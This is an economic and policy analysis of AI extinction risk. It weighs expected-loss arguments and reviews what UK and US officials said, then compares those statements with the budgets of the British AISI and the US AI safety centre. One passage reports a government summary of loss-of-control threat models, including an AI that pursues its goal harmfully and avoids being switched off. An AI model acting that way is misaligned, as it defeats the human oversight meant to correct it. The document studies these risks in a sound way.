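Expected loss has a well-known flaw: when the possible loss has no limit, even a minute probability can outweigh a far more likely disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Suppose someone claims that a physics experiment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10²⁰ future lives. The expected loss is 100 million lives, more than from a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today. The claimant needs no evidence, and anyone else can get a larger expected loss by assuming more future lives.

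But a few percent is much larger than the probabilities governments deal with when they design roads and dams. The ratios for Britain and the United States also count only people alive now, at the values officials use for other risks, so the result doesn't depend on an enormous future population.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also calculates how much risk its planner would accept for the benefits of transformative AI, using an ordinary discount rate of 3% a year. If extinction would come at once, the planner would allow the technology only if the probability of extinction was below 0.28%. If the danger came mainly from AI that people could not correct, and might strike 50 years later, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance of building such AI. Both limits are below the 5% median in most of the surveys of AI researchers, although they depend on the model's assumptions about growth and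 people's aversion to risk.

The objection applies again, however, when the question is what a particular budget achieves. The chance of extinction may be a few percent, but another £60 million might lower it by only one in a million, and nobody could check whether it had. Multiplying that reduction by an immense loss looks much more like Pascal's reasoning. One answer is that many small contributions add up, as they do in road safety. But AI researchers can't see the combined effect in accident statistics, as road engineers can, and have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether testers find dangerous flaws that companies then fix.

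Economists have argued about a similar problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studied what happens when nobody knows the probability of the worst outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, extreme ones are extraordinarily rare. In practice, people must estimate the width from limited data, and the true curve might be wider. Allowing for that gives the distribution a "fat tail", in which the probability of ever worse outcomes falls slowly. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", if the possible loss has no limit, neither does the amount society should pay to avoid it.

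Weitzman wanted a case-by-case "rule of reason" for applying this argument, which could otherwise seem to give every speculative danger a claim on the whole budget. He listed about half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, including asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". He put the chance of a climate cataclysm over the next two centuries at very roughly 1%, about 10,000 times that of a large asteroid impact. He also rejected treating small and imprecise probabilities as zero.

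The economist Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman (2009) had responded to earlier criticism from Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepted that limiting the possible loss removes the infinite result, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

The AI ratios cap the loss at the value of each country's present population. This keeps the expected loss finite, but the ratios remain very sensitive to the value assigned to a life and to whose lives are counted.

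### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several dangers that might each justify large spending, and a country cannot give up 10% of its income for every one of them. Martin and Pindyck show why with two catastrophes that will certainly happen at some future date. Each will halve consumption, and averting each costs 35% of consumption both now and at that date. If current consumption is 1, the choices look like this:

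| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The welfare score is minus the sum of one divided by consumption in each period, so a score closer to zero is better. People would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert either of the two catastrophes, which is more than the 35% it costs. Once they have paid to avert one, they are poorer and would pay only 33% to avert the other, so the best policy is to avert only one.

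The second danger also raises the value of averting the first. People would pay 33% to avert the first catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% when another is also coming, because they expect to be poorer and each remaining pound matters more to them.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven dangers: a severe pandemic, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. For each danger, the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost of doing so. With moderate risk aversion, the best choice is to avert all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger risk aversion, it is to avert all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck describe their inputs as speculative, so the rankings matter less than the finding that the best choice can leave out a danger even when averting it passes a cost-benefit test.

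Martin and Pindyck calculate that people would pay as much to avoid a given chance of death as to avoid a percentage fall in consumption at least five times as large. In *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (2020), they include deaths in the full model and find that people would pay a large amount to avoid major pandemics.

Their work is a serious problem for proposals to spend several percent of GDP on AI alone. It matters much less for small budgets, because the ordinary cost-benefit rule still works when projects are few and small relative to the economy. The US centre's $10 million is about 0.00003% of American GDP. Even $1 billion a year would be only about 0.003%, too little to change what the country could afford to spend on pandemics or climate change.

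### A benefit that every country shares

A lower risk of extinction is a global public good, meaning that one country's protection leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can withhold it from people who did not pay. Suppose a £1 billion research programme would lower the worldwide chance of extinction by one in a million. On average it would save 69 British lives, worth £138 million at £2 million each, and 8,300 lives worldwide, worth £16.6 billion. A British government that counted only its own citizens would therefore refuse to fund the programme alone, even though its worldwide benefits are more than 16 times its cost.

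A programme that one country could justify alone may still go unfunded if each government waits for another to pay. Waiting can be sensible when an ally is already doing the same work and shares the results. But it doesn't explain the present budgets well. The United States has far more to gain than Britain by the official values per life, yet its centre receives much less than AISI.

The earlier ratios already leave out everyone abroad, so this argument does not shrink them. It suggests that the global shortfall could be larger than any national calculation shows. If countries split the cost of the £1 billion programme by population, Britain would pay about £8 million for a benefit of £138 million. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI. An agreement would still have to stop countries from signing and then leaving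 the expensive work to others.

### Law, and who should pay

Public budgets leave out much of what a government can do. When a country makes seat belts compulsory, car buyers pay for the belts and the treasury pays only to write and enforce the law. Requiring companies to test AI models before release would work the same way. Export controls on advanced chips also cost the treasury little, as do agreements that give government testers early access to a model. A government could therefore take the danger seriously and still have a small safety budget.

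Regulation can be expensive for people outside government. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes McGinnis, a critic of regulation, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now because doing so would delay sure benefits to guard against a disputed danger. The paper replies by drawing on Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, who does not require a full cost-benefit test for catastrophic risks but wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal. Regulation is not always the cheapest way. A rule that delays a harmless product by six months might cost society more than a public laboratory that reduced the risk by the same amount.

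Laws also need public money to work. A requirement to test models achieves little if the government employs nobody who can judge the tests, and early access to a model is useless without the staff and computing power to examine it. A fair account of a government's effort would include its laws, the costs they impose and the people who enforce them.

Some people think AI developers should pay for safety because they create the danger and profit from the technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

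Gan models a company that initially devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves progress on schedule, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays the benefits of better AI.

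In Gan's main case, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the period. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51% if it was 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it was 25%. Gan stresses that these figures follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan's main calculation favours taking computing power from customers if the share that can go to them after the capability research ends would exceed 63.5%, and from capability research if it would be lower.

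None of this computing power would appear in a public budget. But developers may not use it as promised, because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and some projects advance both. A company told to spend a third of its research budget on safety could relabel work it already planned, so the government would need its own experts to check.

Counting companies' safety spending would narrow the gap but not close it. If companies spent £6 billion a year on safety, 100 times AISI's planned budget, the British multiple for a 1% risk would fall from 23,000 to about 230. Public money might also achieve less, because the companies could already have funded the best projects.

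## What ministers and officials said about extinction

The multiples calculated earlier for Britain and the United States use extinction probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which reflect the range of expert surveys and forecasts. Anyone who accuses a government of neglecting a danger it has acknowledged also needs to show that its officials accepted such a probability. An official endorses a probability by giving it as a personal or government view ("we are planning for a 2% chance of a flood"), and relays one by reporting it as somebody else's ("engineers put the chance of a flood at 2%"). Very few official statements about extinction from AI contain a probability.

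### Britain in autumn 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the best-known British statement on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed dangers beginning with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and cybercrime. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and read out the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 sentence on extinction, which he attributed to AI experts.

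Sunak immediately qualified the warning, telling people not to lose sleep over it "right now" and adding that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be incredibly serious, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when the developers themselves were worried. So he himself accepted that the danger was possible, called it unlikely and promised action, but he gave no probability, and the sentence he quoted contained none.

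Newspapers made the statement stronger. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the experts' sentence as Sunak's own warning. It also changed a claim about how much priority the risk should get into a claim about how large the risk is. Governments might give AI the same priority as pandemics even if extinction from AI were much less likely than another pandemic.

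The government published three papers on AI risk to accompany the speech, as described in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One of them, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser and had consulted more than 50 experts. The office concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled, but added that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, an AI system would need some control over systems such as weapons or finance, and would have to be able to defeat attempts to stop it.

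The office described three ways this might happen. A system might pursue its goal in a harmful way and avoid being switched off. One company might gain such a lead that its model ran many essential systems, which could then fail together. Or people might come to depend on AI they did not understand and be unable to take back control.

The Government Office for Science marked the paper "Not a statement of government policy", but City AM attributed its main finding to "No10", the prime minister's office.

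The office cited surveys that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068, but it gave no comparable figure for extinction. It called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. It may therefore have omitted a probability of extinction as much because it doubted such forecasts as because of political caution.

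The words "highly unlikely", which the Government Office for Science used for many experts' view of the risk, can't safely be turned into a percentage. British intelligence analysts use a scale called the Probability Yardstick, which gives fixed meanings to seven such terms. PHIA's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, from the office that sets standards for those analysts, defines "remote chance" as anything up to about 5% and "highly unlikely" as about 10% to 20%. On that scale, the Government Office for Science would have reported that many experts put the risk at 10% or more, when it plainly meant that they thought it small. Its paper also described their view as "very low likelihood", which is not a term on the scale. PHIA asks intelligence analysts to explain any such alternative wording, but the paper was not an intelligence assessment.

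The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* contained the longest discussion of loss of control. It described the likelihood as "controversial", with many experts considering it very low and many others concerned that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI. The government concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". That is a reason to fund some research without settling on a probability, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend.

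The last of the three papers, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. It judged that digital dangers, such as cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse, were the most likely to appear and would have the greatest impact by 2025. It looked about two years ahead, so it has little bearing on estimates that run to the end of the century.

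At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not mention extinction and gives no probability. Britain, the United States and China all joined it, which makes it a firmer commitment than a speech by one prime minister, but its wording is much weaker than the sentence Sunak had quoted. A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and the "catastrophic" level in the UK's National Risk Register begins at just over 1,000 deaths.

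### The Lords committee and the risk register

The closest thing to an official British estimate came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) examined the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its witnesses disagreed. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from these models. Stuart Russell thought they were only "a piece of the puzzle" and could not carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve such problems.

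The committee concluded that there was "a non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It thought it "almost certain" that none would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. It wanted ministers to monitor these risks without being distracted from more immediate ones or from the opportunities of AI.

These phrases resemble terms on the Probability Yardstick, but the committee cannot have meant all of them in that sense. "Highly likely" on the yardstick means about 80% to 90%, so if existential risks were highly likely not to materialise within a decade, the chance that they would materialise would be about 10% to 20%. That is well above the 5% limit for a "remote chance". Even "remote chance" alone is imprecise, since it covers both the 5% survey median and one in a million.

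The committee was also speaking for itself, not for the government. Baroness Stowell, its chair, opened a debate on the report on 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). She said the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks. Another peer, who was "deeply worried" by the speed of development, read the "non-zero likelihood" passage aloud, but neither speech made the phrase a government estimate.

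The government did not score extinction from AI as an emergency in the 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of a confidential assessment in which officials score emergencies by likelihood and impact. The government instead treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem that makes other dangers worse.

The register's impact scale is poorly suited to extinction. Its highest level covers any event with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score as one that killed the whole population. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used the scale for other AI dangers but put existential risk in a separate category. For comparison, it cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear war.

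Officials may also leave a risk out of the confidential assessment and set it aside for later review. According to a guide to the assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they may do this if the risk's reasonable worst case has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years, or if "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". The guide covers risks of every kind.

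A 5% chance of extinction over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 50 times the cut-off. An official who accepted that figure could not use the rule on likelihood to exclude extinction from AI. One who shared the Lords committee's view of the next three years might put the near-term chance much lower. It would be easier to exclude extinction under the rule on evidence, because experts disagree so widely, but that would only postpone the decision on whether to include it.

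The cut-off was not designed for losses on this scale. At £2 million a life, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the whole British population is an expected loss of about £1.4 billion, or 23 times AISI's planned annual budget. A danger's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that it deserves little money.

### Ministers and officials under Labour

The strongest wording since Labour took office in July 2024 comes from civil servants. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science found that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The office worked with AISI and DSIT on the report, and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the foreword. In the most extreme of its five scenarios, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by 2030 and misaligned systems pose severe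 risks.

This goes further than the 2023 paper, which only declined to rule out an existential threat. But the Government Office for Science again stated that the report was not policy, and said the likelihood of each scenario was outside its scope. It also left any action by the British government out of the scenarios so that officials could use them to test policies. The scenarios therefore describe what might happen if the UK did nothing, rather than what the government expects.

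The office's method is unlikely to produce a probability. The office distinguishes risk, which analysts can calculate, from deep uncertainty, where they do not even know the range of possible outcomes. It treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain and recommends policies that would work reasonably well in several different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument when they rejected extinction probabilities as a basis for policy.

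Ministers have used more cautious language. In January 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question how it could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, began his reply by expressing the government's optimism about AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

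In the October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced extra money for AISI. According to the Budget text quoted in the trade magazine Professional Security (2026), "the risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed". Healey also announced a unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", in which AI systems acting on their own do something harmful or unauthorised. The unit shows that ministers take loss of control seriously at the scale of individual incidents, but the quoted passages do not mention extinction or put a probability on any danger.

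### The United States

The only official who gave a clear number was Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In November 2023, the hosts of *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, asked for her "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Khan described herself as an optimist and put it at about 15%.

Khan gave that probability as her own view, not as a finding by the commission or the Biden administration. "Doom" can also include disasters that leave people alive. The US centre belonged to the Commerce Department, over which she had no authority, so comparing her 15% with the centre's $10 million would set one official's informal guess against another department's budget.

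Senators more often repeated other people's warnings. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested Altman might have been thinking of jobs, although the words plainly concern survival. In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, devoted one of his private forums on AI to alignment and "doomsday scenarios". The participants discussed p(doom), but most were researchers, executives and campaigners, and their estimates were not the Senate's own.

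In London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons that "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She went further than Sunak by saying this in her own words rather than quoting experts. She gave no probability, and she also argued that existing harms, such as faked images and faulty health care decisions, could feel existential to the people affected.

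Congress had already required the Department of Homeland Security to assess existential risk, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. It covered AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. RAND treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and did not give an official probability of extinction from AI.

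The tone changed under President Trump. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later Trump announced a new Super Intelligence Force. In the post quoted in *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (International Business Times, 2026), he gave it the task of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". In these remarks, the administration presents AI mainly as a contest to win, without accepting or rejecting a particular probability of extinction.

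Some members of Congress have been more worried. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, described artificial superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats facing the country. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal testing programme that would gather evidence on the likelihood of AI incidents such as loss of control.

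### The statements compared

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement before Sunak did, in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She first told members not to underestimate the "very real threats" from AI. Unlike Sunak, she did not follow the quotation with a reassurance that the danger was unlikely, and she also gave no number for it.

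The table lists the main statements by date. The fourth column shows whether the speaker raised extinction or existential risk directly or by quoting someone else.

| Date | Speaker or body | Wording or content | Extinction or existential risk | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Blumenthal, US senator | "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Quoted from Altman | Absent |
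| 13 September 2023 | Von der Leyen, European Commission president | "very real threats" | Quoted from experts | Absent |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak, UK prime minister | "however uncertain and unlikely" | Quoted from experts | Absent |
| October 2023 | Government Office for Science | "insufficient evidence to rule out" | Direct | Absent |
| October 2023 | UK government, discussion paper | "regardless of likelihood" | Loss of control only | Absent |
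| 1 November 2023 | Harris, US vice president | "could endanger the very existence of humanity" | Direct | Absent |
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK government and others, Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned | Absent |
| November 2023 | Khan, FTC chair | p(doom) of about 15% | "Doom", undefined | Endorsed, personally |
| February 2024 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" | Direct | Absent |
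| October 2024 | RAND, for the US government | AI as a danger that worsens others | Direct | Absent |
| February 2025 | Vance, US vice president | "hand-wringing about safety" | Not mentioned | Absent |
| June 2025 | Tokuda, US representative | Superintelligence among the largest existential threats | Direct | Absent |
| June 2026 | Government Office for Science | "potentially even existential harms" | Direct | Absent |
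| 4 October 2026 | Trump, US president | "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" | Not mentioned | Absent |
| October 2026 | Healey, UK chancellor, in the Budget | "the risks increase as AI becomes more capable" | Not mentioned | Absent |

Only Khan gave a number. The others did not cite anyone else's estimate of extinction risk, although the surveys were public and the Government Office for Science cited survey results on when human-level AI might arrive. The "few percent" in the comparison with budgets is therefore an expert estimate that critics have attached to official warnings.

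### Whether repeating a warning adopts its probability

One argument for holding the British government to the experts' figures is that Sunak gave their warning as a reason for leaders to act, and went on to announce a new institute. If the government's response turns out to be far too small for the danger the experts described, it can hardly reply that the warning was only a quotation. On this view, a government that relies on experts to justify acting should also use their estimates to decide how much to do, unless it has better ones.

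The opposite view is that Sunak had no probability to adopt, because the signatories of the extinction statement had not agreed on one. Sunak also told his audience that some experts thought extinction would never happen. If repeating an expert opinion meant adopting it, he would also have committed the government to a probability of zero. The British papers that discussed existential risk most directly carried a notice that they were not policy.

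The second view is right about the number, because no fair reading of Sunak's speech yields 5%, or even 1%. His word "unlikely" could cover anything from one in ten to one in a million, which for Britain would mean an expected loss of anywhere from about £14 trillion to £138 million. Anyone who uses 5% in a calculation should attribute the figure to the researchers who gave it.

But the bridge example still counts against the government. It accepted that extinction was possible and used that possibility to explain its actions, but in the documents described here it never gave a probability range as the basis for its spending. Uncertainty would excuse a wide range, but it does not explain the lack of one, especially when officials are prepared to sort other dangers using a probability threshold of 1 in 100,000.

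The charge of inconsistency applies less well to the United States. Harris spoke for an administration that has left office, and Trump and Vance, in the remarks quoted here, did not accept that AI might cause extinction. Their budget may be much too small, but a critic would have to argue that they are wrong about the danger, not that they are inconsistent. The charge still applies in Britain after the change of government, because the chief scientific adviser's office repeated the warning in 2026, though as advice rather than policy.

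## What the UK and US institutes have been given

The British and American multiples compare an expected loss with £60 million and $10 million a year. DSIT planned the £60 million before the government promised AISI another £120 million. The $10 million is the most that Congress told the US centre's parent agency to give it for fiscal 2026. Neither figure is what an institute spent. The Trump administration and members of Congress have proposed larger sums for the centre, but Congress had not provided any of them by late November 2026.

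### AISI's money year by year

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team meant to build the government's own knowledge of the most capable AI systems. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November, the AI Safety Institute. The £100 million was start-up funding, not an annual budget, so it does not show what the taskforce or the institute cost in any particular year.

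DSIT's research plans give AISI's budget for each year from 2025/26. It falls by 9%, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27, and then stays at £60 million until March 2030. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the 2025/26 budget.

Of the nine research organisations and programmes DSIT listed, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes have their funding cut in 2026/27. AISI is also the only one whose funding stays the same in all four years. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs ambitious scientific projects, rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and DSIT promised to look for chances to give it more. AISI's £240 million over the four years is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT expects to spend on research and development.

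| Financial year | Announced | Planned by DSIT | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £100 million to start the taskforce | – | Not established |
| 2024/25 | – | – | Not established |
| 2025/26 | – | £66 million | Not established |
| 2026/27 | Part of £240 million for four years | £60 million | Year in progress |
| 2027/28 | Part of the same £240 million | £60 million | – |
| 2028/29 | Part of the same £240 million | £60 million | – |
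| 2029/30 | Part of the same £240 million | £60 million | – |
| Not stated | Additional £120 million, October 2026 | – | – |

The £66 million is still a plan. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so any figure for actual spending would appear in DSIT's annual report and accounts. DSIT gave itself room to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and cut those that underperform. In its main estimate for 2026/27, which asks Parliament for the year's money, DSIT warned that allocations may change during the year as ministers find new uses for unspent funds.

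### The additional £120 million

HM Treasury announced the extra money for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) on 24 October, four days before the Budget. It described the money as "an additional £120 million investment" in testing, research and technical standards, but did not give the years it covers. The same announcement gives periods for some smaller items, such as £23 million over the next three years for the AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a news agency report in The Straits Times, repeated the £120 million, also without a period.

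The government has not said which years the £120 million covers, so the annual figure is unknown. If AISI spent it all in one year, its budget for that year would be £180 million. Spread evenly over the three financial years after the Budget, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual total to £100 million. The three-year period is only a guess, though it would match the period for the AI Economics Institute and the end of DSIT's current plans.

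Averaging over the whole planning period requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on how the government divides the extra money between years. If AISI spends all of it by March 2030, its total for the four years from 2026/27 rises from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. For a 1% risk of extinction, Britain's expected loss would then be about 15,000 times AISI's annual budget, down from 23,000 times. The increase is large for AISI, but it barely affects the argument over whether Britain spends too little, because both sides already accept that the expected loss is thousands of times the budget.

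The increase reverses the planned cut. The new average of £90 million a year is 36% more than AISI's 2025/26 budget, before adjusting for inflation. But Parliament approves departments' budgets one year at a time, so it still has to approve any of the £120 million that falls in later years, as well as the £60 million already planned for each of those years.

### Other AI security money in the same Budget

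The Budget also included money for AI security outside AISI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, puts the total for four items, including AISI's funding, at "£415m+". Professional Security listed a fifth item, the £40 million unit for incidents involving rogue AI agents.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
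| AISI | £120 million | Testing and research on advanced AI, and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in computer systems across infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | AI agents that defend against cyberattacks, including a £25 million fund for companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents involving rogue AI agents |

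The five items, including the agentic unit, come to £455 million. Professional Security also reported £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. That sum may include the £130 million for the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield, so adding all three could count the same money twice.

These items differ in how relevant they are to extinction risk. AISI and the agentic unit deal most directly with AI systems that people might fail to control. The biosecurity laboratory uses AI to find dangerous diseases, which could help against an engineered pandemic whether or not AI helped cause it. The two cyber programmes protect networks. As a measure of AI safety spending, AISI's £120 million leaves out some relevant work, while the full £415 million includes many programmes that would do little to stop a misaligned system.

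The biosecurity laboratory will also have up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits let it use the companies' models without paying the usual price, so they are not government spending. Adding them to the £165 million would make the public programme look more than twice as large.

### The US centre's $10 million

The US centre has kept roughly the same budget through two changes of name. Most of the budget documents for 2026 and 2027 call it CAISI, its name from 2025 until autumn 2026, while PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses the newer name, CAISSI. It is funded through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

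According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. American fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The Biden administration had asked for more for fiscal 2025, but Congress did not provide it and passed a full-year stopgap law instead of a regular spending bill.

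Congress gave more detailed instructions for fiscal 2026. In the statement accompanying the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress directed NIST to put "no less than" $55 million into AI research and measurement, and allowed "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through the centre. The $55 million minimum covers all of NIST's work on AI, and NIST could follow both instructions while giving the centre less than $10 million.

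NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million. This is $1 million above the maximum in the statement, and the reason is unclear. The difference changes the American multiple by less than a tenth.

| Fiscal year | Requested or proposed | Provided by Congress | Spent by the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | $10 million | No separate figure |
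| 2025 | More than Congress provided | $10 million | No separate figure |
| 2026 | – | Up to $10 million | No separate figure |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million requested; $20 million in an authorisation bill | Stopgap until 11 December 2026 | Year in progress |

NIST reports spending for its AI programme as a whole, but not for the centre. In fiscal 2025 it had $51.0 million for AI, but its obligations (legal commitments such as salaries, contracts and grants) came to only $38.2 million, about three-quarters of that. At the same rate, the centre would have committed about $7.5 million of its own $10 million. In fiscal 2026 NIST expected AI obligations of $70.0 million against new funding of $56.0 million, presumably because it had money left over from the year before.

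Staffing followed a similar pattern. NIST had 81 posts for AI work in fiscal 2025 but only 67 full-time-equivalent staff. This gap shows why the amount Congress provides is a poor substitute for a figure for actual spending. It does not prove that the centre struggled to spend its money, because NIST's AI programme includes many people outside the centre.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by La Nación, the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency then filled in.

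### The request for 2027

The Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget for fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the increase as $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's submission lists it as $16 million, for a total of $27 million.

The two versions probably differ because they start from different baselines. Congress provided $56.0 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $73.0 million for 2027, an increase of $17.0 million. The submission first adds $0.9 million to the 2026 figure for rising costs, so it shows an increase of $16.1 million to reach the same total.

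In the submission, NIST allots $11 million of the $16 million to rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems and the other $5 million to research and published evaluations. The money would create 34 posts. NIST assumed that some would be empty for part of the year, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Pay and benefits would take about $5.1 million. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, other services, computing and communications, and equipment.

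With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight rapid testing reports in 2027 instead of four, and twelve by 2029 instead of five. These targets look doubtful because the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Expanding AI work was the only programme increase in a submission that would cut funding for most of NIST. Gates and Szakal showed funding for NIST's laboratories falling from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a cut of 14%, even with the extra AI money included. Quantum research and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their budgets after the adjustment for rising costs.

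The administration wanted the centre to promote American AI and study Chinese models, as well as test for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It did not cite extinction risk as a reason for the request. If Congress granted the full $28 million, the American multiple for a 1% risk would fall from 4.8 million to about 1.7 million.

### Authorisation bills

A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would give the centre a permanent place in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026.

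The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice what the centre has been getting, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

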